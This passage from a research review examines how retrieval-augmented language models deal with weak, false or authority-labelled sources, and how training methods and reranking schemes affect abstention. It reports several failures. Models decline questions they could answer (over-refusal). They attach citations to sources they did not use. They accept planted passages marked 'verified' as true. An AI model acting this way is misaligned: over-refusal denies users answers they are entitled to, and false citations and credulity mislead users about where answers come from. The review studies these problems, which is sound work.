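The check clearly reduced false answers in three models, barely reduced them in two, and increased them in o4-mini. In every model, it also eliminated more correct answers than false ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on true passages fell by 15.6 points, while its rate of false answers fell by 10.7 points. If half of all passages were false, the check would be worth using with this model only if a wrong answer did at least about 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer did good. For DeepSeek-V3, the harm would have to be more than four times the good.

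Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed mostly by declining to answer more often. Of the 247 false answers it stopped repeating, 243 became "NOT_SUPPORTED", but so did 290 answers that had been correct. Moon's instruction to abstain was similarly indiscriminate. This is partly excusable here because the true and false passages looked alike and neither had a publisher. A strict policy would have rejected both, but the model accepted most of them.

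For older events, which the models often knew about, asking them to check the passages with the Verify prompt raised o4-mini's rate of repeating false answers from 33.9% to 87.0% and GPT-5.1's from 42.7% to 74.8%. Most of the additional false answers replaced correct ones. The models could have rejected the false passages from memory, but the prompt gave the passages priority. A false passage can also pass most of the prompt's checks if it is relevant, sufficient and self-consistent.

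To separate the effects of the check and the priority rule, Lai and Huang tested further prompts on 902 of the recent questions. Giving the passage priority without a check raised the rate of repeating false answers to about 97% in all five models they compared. Replacing that prompt with Verify lowered the rate by between 1.8 points in o4-mini and 17.5 points in Llama 4 Maverick. The check probably helps somewhat, but in o4-mini the priority rule raised the rate by far more than the check lowered it. The prompts also differ in other wording, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate either effect.

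A prompt called Adversarial-Aware worked better. The researchers warned models that the passage might be deliberately misleading, and told them to prioritize their own knowledge and not to be misled by "a context that sounds authoritative but contradicts facts you know". On older events, this lowered the rate at which all five models repeated false answers, and accuracy on true passages changed by less than one point. The rate also fell on questions that a model couldn't answer correctly without a passage, from 76.4% to 54.1% for GPT-5.1 and from 91.6% to 68.6% for DeepSeek-V3.

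On the 902 recent questions, the warning was tested only with o4-mini. The model repeated 75.2% of the false answers, down from 82.3% at baseline, and lost 2.5 points of accuracy on true passages. This is a better trade-off than any model achieved with Verify, but o4-mini is still far from reliable. One reason may be that the prompt instructs a model with no prior knowledge to "use the context cautiously" without giving it a standard for rejecting a lone passage.

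The six models date from December 2024 to November 2025. Language models also wrote the passages and graded the replies, and no person checked the grades. A second grading model agreed with the first on 92% of a balanced sample of 200 replies, so grading errors are unlikely to explain the larger changes.

### Only weak sources, a rule against them, and permission to decline

In one SMeL Test task, Ahdritz and Kleiman gave models a single untrustworthy document and 15 irrelevant web pages, all labelled with web addresses. They instructed the models to ignore sources that weren't unambiguously trustworthy and allowed them to answer "I don't know". Under that instruction, a model shouldn't answer from a lone forum post.

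The 600 questions were about figures, such as the budget of an invented government agency. GPT-4o wrote the documents in the style of fan fiction, rambling texts with no known author, and posts on 4chan, an anonymous and unmoderated forum. As a source, a 4chan post is very similar to the anonymous post about the Vessing Bridge.

The table compares the 4chan results with those from the test's other task, in which a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. In the first column of results, failure means repeating the forum's figure, and in the second it means not giving the encyclopedia's.

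| Model | Failures with 4chan alone | Failures with 4chan against *Encyclopaedia Britannica* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 18.3% |
| o4-mini | 95.8% | 1.3% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 10.3% |

o3 almost always chose the encyclopedia over the forum, and almost always repeated the forum when the encyclopedia was absent. Its instructions covered both cases. In practice, it treated a rule to ignore untrustworthy sources as a rule to prefer better ones. A developer who tested the instruction only on conflicting sources would conclude that it worked.

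Reasoning before answering didn't prevent this. Reasoning models did much better than others when sources conflicted, but o3 and o4-mini failed nearly every time when given a single weak source. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only clear exception among them, and its failure rate rose to 46.7% for the texts of unknown authorship and 71.3% for fan fiction. Oddly, it relied on fan fiction more often than on posts from an anonymous forum, perhaps because a story that mentions a budget in passing gives fewer signs of unreliability than an inflammatory post, even though the story's web address identifies it as fiction.

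These results are strong evidence that the instruction was not enough for models of that period. They provide less evidence about what the instruction changed, because Ahdritz and Kleiman didn't run the single-source task without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro might have declined just as often if they had only told it that it could say "I don't know". They also didn't run the task with an encyclopedia article as the only source, so Gemini's lower failure rate could mean either that it judged sources well or that it was generally more willing to decline.

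No experiment by the other four groups settles whether a model can be made to answer "unknown" when only low-authority sources are available. Ashkinaze and colleagues varied the reliability of sources but required a number, and Zhou and colleagues also required an answer. Foo and colleagues let the model decline but removed the answer. Lai and Huang also let the model decline, but they supplied false answers without naming a source.

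Some evidence suggests that Gemini's caution was partly general. In another experiment, Ahdritz and Kleiman paired real Reuters articles with unreliable articles on the same events, and inserted a small contradictory detail into each pair, such as the colour of someone's shirt. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "I don't know" in 22% of cases, although it had the Reuters version and was instructed to disregard untrustworthy documents. When the researchers asked it to explain, it typically replied that the documents conflicted and that the Reuters one was more trustworthy.

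## How instructions are ignored or taken too far

Ahdritz and Kleiman found that models repeated sources they had been told to ignore and sometimes declined to answer when they had a good source. Researchers have demonstrated only some of the mechanisms that could produce such errors. None of those demonstrations combined an instruction about source authority with only low-authority sources, so they apply to that case by analogy.

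| Failure | Proposed mechanism | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model repeats a weak source | It treats the instruction as a ranking and picks the best source it has | Conjecture, though the SMeL results fit it |
| The model cites a source it didn't use | It answers from parametric knowledge and adds a citation | Shown in small models |
| The model doesn't examine the source | It answers from a search result without opening the page | Shown, including in a commercial model from 2026 |
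| The model declines a question it could answer | It treats unhelpful documents as a reason to refuse | Shown for irrelevant documents, conjecture for weak ones |
| The model accepts any label that claims authority | It responds to the wording of the label | Shown for labels, conjecture that an authority instruction makes it worse |

### A preference read as a ranking

Even when an instruction sets a minimum standard for sources, a model may simply use the best source available. o3 seemed to do this when it chose an encyclopedia over a forum but relied on the forum when it had nothing better.

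No experiment shows that ranking is the cause, though models do have a fairly stable order of sources to apply. Schuster and colleagues found that their 13 models largely agreed on how to rank the four source types, with an average Kendall's W of 0.74 (0 means no agreement and 1 complete agreement). A simpler explanation is that a model copies whatever passage answers the question and compares sources only when passages conflict.

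An experiment could test whether models treat the instruction as a ranking of sources or simply copy what they are given. It would supply weak sources that disagree, such as an anonymous post that gives 18 tonnes and a village newsletter that gives 15. If models rank the sources, adding the instruction should move answers towards the newsletter's figure without producing more "unknown" replies. If they copy, adding it should change little.

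### An answer from memory with a citation attached

A model can also bypass an instruction about sources by answering from memory. To detect this, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, had a model answer factual questions from retrieved passages and found a value, such as a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They replaced it in the passages with a false value and asked again. If the model gave the false value, it was using the passages; if it repeated the original, it was using its memory.

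Among the cases with a clear result, 1.2% of answers came from memory in the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters), 13.3% in the largest (14 billion), and 15.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. The rates depend on the edit. When the researchers moved dates by only two to five years, the 14-billion-parameter model's rate fell to 8.5%. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still included a citation, although the value they gave no longer appeared in any passage. Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim was no better than chance at telling these answers from the others.

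*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) tested how such citations get attached. Khan and Bhuyan told Qwen2.5-7B to use only the numbered passages, to cite one per sentence, and to reply "I don't know" if the passages fell short. They then copied four words from the model's answer into a passage it hadn't cited. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After the edit, it gave the same answer but cited a plot summary of a Batman television episode. Citations moved for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Matching words can therefore attract a citation, but the answers may still have come from the supporting passage rather than the model's memory, since that passage was still in the prompt.

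The model has memorized little about an obscure bridge, so this mechanism matters more for questions whose answers it has partly memorized. If a model is told to cite only official sources, the mechanism could also lead it to cite the county's web page for a figure it memorized or took from a forum. Readers would then have less reason to doubt the figure than if the model had cited the forum. Nobody has measured whether authority instructions make this more common.

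A model's memory can also help it give a good hedged answer. In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model in Abbas and colleagues' study gave both the edited passage's value and the value from its memory, with a warning that the source seemed wrong.

### Pages the model never opened

A search tool usually returns a list of titles and addresses, each with a snippet of a few lines of text. To see more, the model has to open the page. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) measured how often models skip this step, using questions about 225 facts that had changed since the models' training, such as athletes' clubs, company executives and the text of drug labels.

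GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of the three GPT-5.6 models, answered from snippets alone 53.6% of the time when it used OpenAI's own search tool. In a controlled setup with ten fixed results per question, Luna did so only 9.9% of the time, so the behavior seems to depend on the search tool as well as the model. Across the models tested in that setup, the share ranged from 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 76.0% for qwen3-8b.

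In one test, the researchers asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive. Luna ran one search, restricted to PayPal's website, received 18 results, opened none and answered that he was, although Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier. An instruction to prefer authoritative sources would probably have led Luna to the same website, but the article it cited there was out of date. A model that judges authority from the address alone can follow such an instruction without reading the page.

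In the controlled setup, 6.4% of the answers based only on snippets were out of date, compared with 1.3% of those that cited a page the model had opened. The models chose which pages to open, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the questions. A smaller test gives better evidence that reading the page matters. The researchers asked about 50 athletes who had changed clubs, and each question included a claim that named the old club. When gemma-4-31b had to find the right page in the search results, it accepted 14 of the claims, all without opening a page. When the researchers put the page in the prompt, it accepted none. Asking for sources hardly helped, since it still accepted 13 claims when it had to search.

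Reading only snippets could make a question look as if it had only weak sources when it doesn't. Snippets contained the current answer for 90% of the finance facts but only 8% of the drug-label facts, which are parts of long documents. The county's register, a table of several hundred bridges, is probably more like a drug label. The forum thread's snippet would show "18 tonnes", while the register's might show only the top of the table. The model would then see only the forum's figure, even though the register was in the list.

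An instruction may also lose influence during a long search because it appears before everything the model retrieves. Walters and colleagues repeated the full prompt after each page a model opened. This corrected 41 of 157 failures in a task where models had to find the outdated line in a list of facts. Repeating an instruction about source authority might work as well, but that is conjecture.

Most of the prompts allowed the reply "CANNOT VERIFY". But the models were given no instruction about source authority, and in the controlled setup a page with the right answer was always available. The study therefore doesn't show how often they would skip the check when every source is weak.

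### Refusing questions the model could answer

Muhamed and colleagues tested more than 30 models and found that some were too confident and others too cautious. Receiving only unhelpful documents can make a model too cautious. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) gives the example of the date on which the 2022 Winter Olympics ended. A model may know that it was 20 February, but reply "I don't know" when it receives a passage about a new bobsleigh event at those Games.

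The researchers identified questions that a model could usually answer without documents, then added ten passages to the prompt. The table gives the results on these questions for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024.

| Documents in the prompt | Known questions declined | Known questions answered wrongly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 21.7% |
| Ten irrelevant | 35.5% | 50.0% |
| One relevant and nine irrelevant | 0% | 1.3% |

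Irrelevant passages increased both refusals and wrong answers. Across all the questions, including those the model didn't know, only about half of its refusals were warranted when it was given ten irrelevant passages. One relevant passage stopped the refusals, even among nine irrelevant ones.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues reduced over-refusal by first checking whether the model could answer without documents. They sampled several such answers and treated agreement among them as a sign that it could. They applied a confidence threshold for declining only when the model seemed unable to answer correctly either with or without the documents. Compared with applying a threshold to every question, this lowered the over-refusal rate from 77.0% to 28.2% and raised the share of correct answers and proper refusals from 43.7% to 52.3%.

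The passages in this experiment were irrelevant rather than low-authority. A strict authority instruction might have a similar effect, because it tells the model to ignore low-authority pages. If a search for the closing date returned only forum posts, a model told to use only authoritative sources could reply "unknown" to a question it can answer from memory. This is conjecture, and some developers would want that reply anyway.

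Refusals are also hard to judge when a system searches only authoritative sources. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared seven systems on 3,772 questions about medicines, with reference answers from databases such as those of the US Food and Drug Administration. DrugClaw, the researchers' own system, searches a fixed list of official and scientific sources, with a web search as a fallback, and is meant to decline when it finds too little evidence. The table covers the six systems that used GPT-5-mini. A refusal counts as warranted if the reference answer was "no data".

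| System | Questions declined | Refusals that were warranted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DrugClaw, simpler version | 41% | 91% |
| DrugClaw, fuller version | 48% | 97% |
| DeepEvidence | 37% | 1–5% |
| Biomni | 49% | 1–5% |
| GPT-5-mini alone | 74% | 1–5% |
| ToolUniverse | 88% | 1–5% |

DrugClaw looks far better than the others, but the figures are hard to reconcile. A language model judged the replies, and the right-hand column omits refusals on which it gave no usable verdict. It gave no usable verdict on 30% of the simpler DrugClaw version's replies and 47% of the fuller version's. If 91% of all the simpler version's refusals were warranted, "no data" would be the right answer to at least 37% of the questions. ToolUniverse answered only 12% of the questions, so it would have correctly declined at least 25%. More than a quarter of its refusals would then be warranted, but the reported share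 is at most 5%. Either the 91% doesn't extend to the unscored refusals, or the judge rejected other systems' refusals that gave a different reason, as its rules allowed it to do.

DrugClaw also had an advantage because the researchers produced the reference answers by querying the databases through what appear to be DrugClaw's own search tools. When DrugClaw's answer and the reference answer are both "no data", this may mean only that the same tool found nothing both times.

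The 74% for GPT-5-mini alone may not be over-refusal. Without a database, the model can hardly know how many adverse reactions to a drug people have reported, so "unknown" can be the right reply even though the answer exists. The 88% for ToolUniverse is harder to justify because that system had lookup tools.

### Any label that claims authority

Telling a model to respect authority is only useful if the model can distinguish real authority from a claim to it. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions with two possible answers, then added a note that read "According to the verified source, the answer is" followed by the wrong one. The note didn't identify the source or who had verified it. The table shows how often models switched to the wrong answer after being right without the note.

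| Model | Wrong without the note | Correct answers that flipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok-4.20 | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 53.2% | 82.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.9% | 65.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 10.0% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25.1% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 44.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3.1% | 0.6% |

With only two options to choose from, some of the initially correct answers were lucky guesses, and abandoning a guess is reasonable when a good source contradicts it. OLMo-3.1 was wrong about as often as a coin toss, so we can infer little from its flip rate about whether it would abandon an answer that wasn't a guess. But GPT-5.4, Grok-4.20 and Gemma-4 were right at least 90% of the time, and guessing would account for only about a tenth of their correct answers, so they clearly abandoned answers that weren't guesses. Gemini-3.1-Pro shows that a model needn't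 respond this way, although the scoring software couldn't read nearly a quarter of its replies.

The wording of the label had a large effect. Gemma-4 gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time when the note began "One source suggests the answer might be", compared with about 67% with the "verified source" label. In most cases, the models were also much less responsive to users than to the notes. When the user claimed to be a domain expert and suggested the wrong answer, GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 were hardly more likely to be wrong than with no suggestion.

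Kumar and Chopra also looked for this difference inside the open-weight models. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. The researchers averaged these numbers over prompts with the misleading source note, and subtracted the average for the same questions without it. The result is a direction v, which they scaled to length 1. They calculated another direction for the user's suggestion in the same way. To remove a direction from the model's numbers h at a given layer, they computed

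h′ = h − (h · v)v,

which deletes the part of h that lies along v and keeps the rest. The table gives the resulting change in how often three models followed the wrong suggestion, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction removed | Suggestion from the source | Suggestion from the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
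| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing the source direction or the user direction mainly affected how the model responded to that kind of suggestion. The separation is only partial in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user at least as much as removing the user direction did. The two directions also overlap heavily, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.99. Still, the results suggest that training a model not to flatter its users won't reliably stop it from accepting claims from a page whose text says it is verified.

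Removing a closely related "authority direction" cut Qwen3.5's agreement with wrong sources on trivia from 42.7% to 5.2%. The researchers didn't test whether the model still followed correct sources afterwards, so it might also ignore reliable sources such as a county register.

Because the notes appeared outside any document, the results probably overstate the risk for RAG systems. When Kumar and Chopra put the same claim in a block formatted as a retrieved document, the share of wrong answers in four open models fell from 83–98% to 41–70%. That is still high, and anyone who plants a page in a data void can write "verified" on it. The models had no authority instruction and no "unknown" option. Nobody has tested whether an instruction to prioritise authority would make them check such claims more carefully or believe them more readily.

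A label can also state a level of expertise. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. The researchers added a line saying that a person of a certain rank "thinks the answer is" a particular option. Wrong endorsements generally hurt accuracy more when they came from people of higher rank. On one set of medical questions, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B was 54.3% accurate without an endorsement. A wrong endorsement from a first-year medical student lowered its accuracy by 1.9 points, one from a chief resident by 9.3, and one from a board-certified physician by 35.6. The physician's endorsement also made the model more confident overall.

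Much of this is sensible, because experts are usually more reliable than students. A correct endorsement from the physician raised the same model's accuracy by 38.1 points, so following physicians would help on average if they were right at least about half the time. It is still risky, because the model can't check the title and an anonymous post can claim any title. The researchers read the answer from the model's probabilities for each option, so their results don't show whether a model that reasoned in writing would question the title. The models also couldn't decline to answer.

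### One question under three instructions

In a hypothetical example, retrieval for the Vessing Bridge question again returns only the forum post and the travel page, which both give 18 tonnes.

| Instruction | Literal reading | Lax reading | Overcautious reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Prefer authoritative sources" | "18 tonnes", because there is nothing better to prefer | "18 tonnes, according to a travel guide", as if the page were a good source | "Unknown", because the model treats the preference as a requirement |
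| "Use only authoritative sources" | No figure from these pages, but the model may either decline or guess from memory | "18 tonnes", because the model counts the travel page as authoritative | "Unknown", even if the model reliably knows the limit from its training |
| "If no authoritative source answers, say unknown" | "Unknown" | "18 tonnes", because the model accepts agreement between two pages in place of authority | "Unknown", even if retrieval later returns the county register |

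Only the last instruction, read literally, requires the reply "unknown". "Use only authoritative sources" excludes both pages but doesn't specify what to do next, so the model could still answer from memory. The literal and overcautious readings of the last instruction lead to the same reply here, so a developer would have to add the county register and ask again to tell them apart.

All three wordings leave the model to decide what "authoritative" means, which is difficult for sources of middling quality. *The Synthetic Web* (2026), which tests search agents on artificial websites with assigned credibility scores, left out sites of medium credibility because models in pilot runs struggled to tell them from good and bad ones. A developer can partly avoid this problem by naming the acceptable source, as in "If no page from the county states the limit, reply 'unknown' and tell the user to ask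 the county." This works for questions about bridges, but a general search assistant would need such a rule for every kind of question.

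## Training and system rules that produce "unknown"

Developers can avoid depending on how a model interprets "authoritative" by training it to decline, or by writing software that scores the sources and acts on the scores. Researchers have built systems of both kinds, but most only favor good documents over bad ones. If retrieval returned only the forum post and the travel page, most of these systems would still answer 18 tonnes.

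The tests mainly used open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, released between 2023 and 2025, so the accuracy figures are dated. But the arithmetic of the scoring rules is the same for any model.

### Training with credibility labels

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, made an early attempt to train models to use a label on each document. They marked passages as high, medium or low in credibility, according to how well each matched the question. GPT-3.5 then received the question, the labeled passages and the correct answer, and wrote an explanation that discussed the passages in light of their labels and ended with that answer. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models on about 15,000 such examples, minimizing

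L = −Σ log p(yᵢ | question, labeled passages, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁),

where yᵢ is the i-th token of the explanation. This trains the model to write explanations of the same kind for new questions.

In the tests, the label could also reflect a document's age and source. Let R be its relevance and S the reliability of its source, both on a scale from 1 to 3. Let T be the time between publication and the question, and t the time after which news on the subject goes stale. Then

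credibility = min(max(R − ⌊T/t⌋, 1), S).

One test used 480 multiple-choice questions about the news. At its hardest setting, three quarters of the articles were fakes written by language models. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model | Articles without labels | Articles with labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 23.1% | 40.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 17.9% | 21.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, trained on labels | – | 44.2% |
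| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 20.4% | 31.5% |
| Mistral-7B, trained on labels | – | 61.3% |

Training clearly helped the models use the labels. The prompt included a mild authority instruction, to take credibility into account, but it didn't offer "unknown" as a reply, and a genuine article was always available. If every document were labeled "low", a model trained this way would probably still answer, because every explanation it learned from ended with an answer.

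The formula also gives irrelevant documents and weak sources the same label. The county register is a long table that poorly matches the question about the Vessing Bridge, so it might have R = 1 and S = 3. The forum post might have R = 3 and S = 1, and both documents would get a credibility of 1.

### Training that rewards "I don't know"

In *Divide-Then-Align*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models to give "I don't know" as one possible answer. They started with three Llama models that other researchers had already trained to cope with irrelevant passages. Two of those three never declined a question, even when prompted to.

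The researchers first sorted questions by whether the model knew the answer and whether the retrieved passages contained it. They tested the model's memory by sampling several answers without giving it the passages, and had GPT-4o check the passages for the answer. They then built pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected.

| Model knows the answer | Passages contain it | Preferred reply | Rejected replies |
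| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | The correct answer | "I don't know" |
| Yes | No | The correct answer | "I don't know", wrong answers prompted by the passages |
| No | Yes | The correct answer | "I don't know", wrong answers |
| No | No | "I don't know" | Wrong answers, and also the correct answer, which would be a lucky guess |

The main part of the training is direct preference optimization, which makes preferred replies more probable relative to rejected ones. For each pair, the loss is

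−log σ(τ[r(preferred) − r(rejected)]),

where r is the log probability of a reply, τ is a constant and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Two further terms reward the model for writing the preferred reply and for identifying which row of the table a question belongs to.

On 3,000 questions from three standard collections, with three Wikipedia passages each, the trained Llama-2-7B declined 65.0% of the questions it should have declined, up from none before this training. But 38% of its refusals were on questions it should have answered, and the share of answerable questions it got right fell from 70.2% to 63.7%. Training worked best when 70% of the training examples had "I don't know" as the answer. With 10%, the model hardly ever declined. With 90%, it declined barely more of the unanswerable questions than with 70%, and it got only 43.4% of answerable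 questions right.

This training doesn't teach a model to judge sources. If an anonymous post gives the right weight limit, the passages contain the answer and the model learns to repeat it, but if another anonymous post that may look exactly like the first gives a wrong limit, the model learns to say "I don't know".

A calculation shows what the model would learn from many such posts. Suppose a share p of them are right, and the training data include each wrong post k times for every time they include a right one. Let z be τ times the difference in log probability between repeating the post's figure and saying "I don't know". The average loss is proportional to

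−p log σ(z) − k(1 − p) log σ(−z),

which is smallest when σ(z) = p/(p + k(1 − p)). The model then prefers to repeat the figure only if p > k/(1 + k). This is Chow's threshold, with k in place of the penalty c. So in principle preference training could produce calibrated abstention for each type of source, if the prompts named the source and the developer chose k to match the stakes. The calculation ignores the two further loss terms, and Sun and colleagues didn't try this. In their main experiments the passages all came from Wikipedia, which gave the model no differences in authority to learn from.

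One experiment did test definite but false claims. It counted passages with altered facts as passages without the answer, and used 4,500 examples to train a model and 1,500 more to test it. The model's abstention F1, the harmonic mean of abstention precision and recall, was above 81%. This is encouraging, but the training and test examples came from the same dataset, so the model may have learned to recognize that dataset's alterations. A false figure for an obscure bridge in an ordinary forum post may contain no such clue.

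### ERA and conflicting evidence

Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, published in April, kept the four groups and the preference pairs but changed how much each example counts in training. They added two small networks to the language model. One reads the question with the passages and the other reads the question alone. Each produces four numbers, e₁ to e₄, which measure the evidence that the question belongs to each group. The method converts them into degrees of belief bₖ and a remaining uncertainty u:

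S = Σ(eₖ + 1), bₖ = eₖ/S, u = 4/S.

Suppose the network that reads the passages produces evidence of 12 for the group in which only the passages contain the answer, and zero for the others. Then S is 16, the belief in that group is 0.75 and the uncertainty is 0.25. If the network produces no evidence for any group, the uncertainty is 1.

The method then adds up each network's belief that the passages support the answer (s) and that they don't (n). The conflict between the two networks is

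κ = s(question) × n(passages) + n(question) × s(passages),

and the preference loss for the example has the weight

w = 1 + γκ(1 − u(passages)),

where γ is a constant. Training therefore concentrates on cases where the two networks disagree and the one that reads the passages is fairly certain.

On the same three collections of questions, Shin and colleagues compared this with the earlier method.

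| Model | Training | Answerable questions answered correctly | Abstention recall | Abstention precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | Divide-Then-Align | 43.6% | 47.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | ERA | 62.2% | 40.8% | 71.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Divide-Then-Align | 49.0% | 59.6% | 48.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ERA | 53.7% | 75.9% | 50.6% |

ERA did better overall with both models, although with Qwen3-8B it answered more of the questions it should have declined. About half of the Llama model's refusals were still on questions it should have answered.

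A second test used questions about events from 2010 to 2025, with news articles as passages, some of which the researchers had altered to support a false answer. The older method made Qwen3-8B decline to answer almost indiscriminately, which suggests the model had memorized which training questions to refuse. ERA roughly doubled the F1 score for answers while keeping a high score for abstention. The articles again had no labels distinguishing reputable publishers from poor ones.

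ERA's extra signal also adds little when a question is obscure. If the network that reads only the question has no evidence, both of its beliefs are zero, so κ is zero, w is 1, and the example counts no more than it would in ordinary preference training. This happens with a forum post about the Vessing Bridge, because nothing in the model's memory conflicts with the post.

### Weighting documents and sources

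Software can also apply credibility scores without retraining the model. It can do this when it selects passages, while the model reads them, or after the model answers.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, published in July, apply them during selection. They multiply each document's similarity to the question by a number λ that depends on the type of source:

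score = similarity × λ.

λ is set by hand at 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government sources, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user posts, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. The program takes the 15 most similar documents and keeps the five with the highest scores.

The test used ten health questions and 120 documents, ten of which were deliberately misleading. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The share of misleading ones fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, and it rose for two of the ten questions. The sample is tiny, and the researchers tested only retrieval, so no model generated an answer or declined to give one.

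CrAM applies the scores inside the model. Language models contain many attention heads, units that control how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CrAM*, reduce the attention that tokens from less credible documents receive. They first rescale the credibility score sᵢ of each document:

s̄ᵢ = (sᵢ − min s)/(max s − min s).

They then multiply the attention on each token by its document's rescaled score, using 1 for tokens outside the documents, and normalize the results to sum to one. They test this change on one attention head at a time and apply it only to the heads where it most reduces the probability of a known wrong answer.

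In the main test, each question came with four good Wikipedia passages and one false article. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B gave the exact answer to TriviaQA questions, with perfect scores and with scores from GPT-3.5.

| Method | Perfect scores | GPT-3.5 scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| Scores in the prompt | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| Removal of low-scoring documents | – | 57.7% |
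| CrAM | 64.4% | 62.2% |

With only the four good passages, the model reached 64.3%, so CrAM almost removed the damage from the false article. Deng and colleagues suggest that CrAM was helped by false articles that named the right answer in order to deny it. With Llama-2-13B, putting perfect scores in the prompt lowered accuracy from 28.0% to 23.1%, while CrAM raised it to 59.9%. This is a good reason to have the software apply the scores where it can, rather than rely on the model to do so. But the tests used at most three false articles, always alongside the four good passages, and CrAM has no step for declining to answer.

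RA-RAG applies weights after the model has answered. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, have a model answer the question separately from each source's documents. If source i gives the answer yᵢ and has the weight vᵢ, the system returns the answer u with the largest total

V(u) = Σ vᵢ over all sources for which yᵢ = u.

The program estimates the weights from a set of practice questions. It starts with equal weights, takes a vote on each question, and calculates ŵᵢ, the share of source i's answers that match the winning answers. With N sources, the new weight for source i is vᵢ = Nŵᵢ − 1. The program repeats these steps until the weights settle. To answer a user's question, it checks the sources from most to least reliable until it finds four with relevant information.

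One test question was when season 8 of the TV series *Shameless* would return. Two sources with estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32 gave November 2018, one with 0.89 gave November 2017, and three had no answer. A simple majority vote returned 2018, while RA-RAG correctly returned 2017. If the reliable source had also lacked the date, 2018 would have been the only candidate and RA-RAG would have returned it.

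Hwang and colleagues also simulated nine sources, each right either 90% or 10% of the time. RA-RAG held up well with up to seven bad sources, whereas simple majority voting got much worse with more than four. At least one source was always good, but each source had relevant documents for only 60% of questions. With seven bad sources, both good ones would have had nothing on about 16% of questions, if the gaps were independent. Those questions are very close to the low-authority-only case. The overall accuracy includes them but doesn't show what the system did with them.

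In RA-RAG, a separate program scores how well the documents support each answer and replaces poorly supported answers with "I don't know". But an answer of 18 tonnes passes this check because the forum post supports it.

### Credibility from agreement

All these weights have to come from somewhere, and a new source has no record. Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, avoid the need for one by scoring documents on their agreement with one another. The method compares the documents by the numbers an encoder gives them, and assumes that an ideal true document would lie close to most of the retrieved ones. If δ is the squared distance between two documents, the estimated squared distance of document i from the true one is

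½(δᵢⱼ + δᵢₖ − δⱼₖ),

where j and k are two other documents. The credibility of document i is 1 divided by this distance. The software either puts the scores in the prompt or uses them to adjust the model's attention.

Suppose retrieval returns the county register and two forum posts that copy each other. The squared distance is 0.2 between the posts and 0.8 between the register and either post. Each post is then ½(0.2 + 0.8 − 0.8) = 0.1 from the supposed truth and has a credibility of 10. The register is the best source, but because the posts agree with each other, it is 0.7 from the supposed truth and has the lowest credibility, about 1.4.

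CrEst never declines to answer, and Adila and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail when more than half of the documents are unreliable. They consider this rare, which may be true in general, but one would expect it in a data void. They tested Mistral-7B, Mistral Nemo and Gemma-7B on five sets of questions, and the results were mostly positive and sometimes modest. Putting CrEst's scores in the prompt raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 60.3% to 63.5% on PopQA, a set of questions about less well-known subjects, but lowered Gemma-7B's from 26.6% to 22.6% on HotpotQA. They also replaced the right answer in up to 80% of the documents for PopQA. CrEst handled this better than a rival method, but its scores separated true and altered documents less well as the alterations increased.

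### Why relative scores can't reject everything

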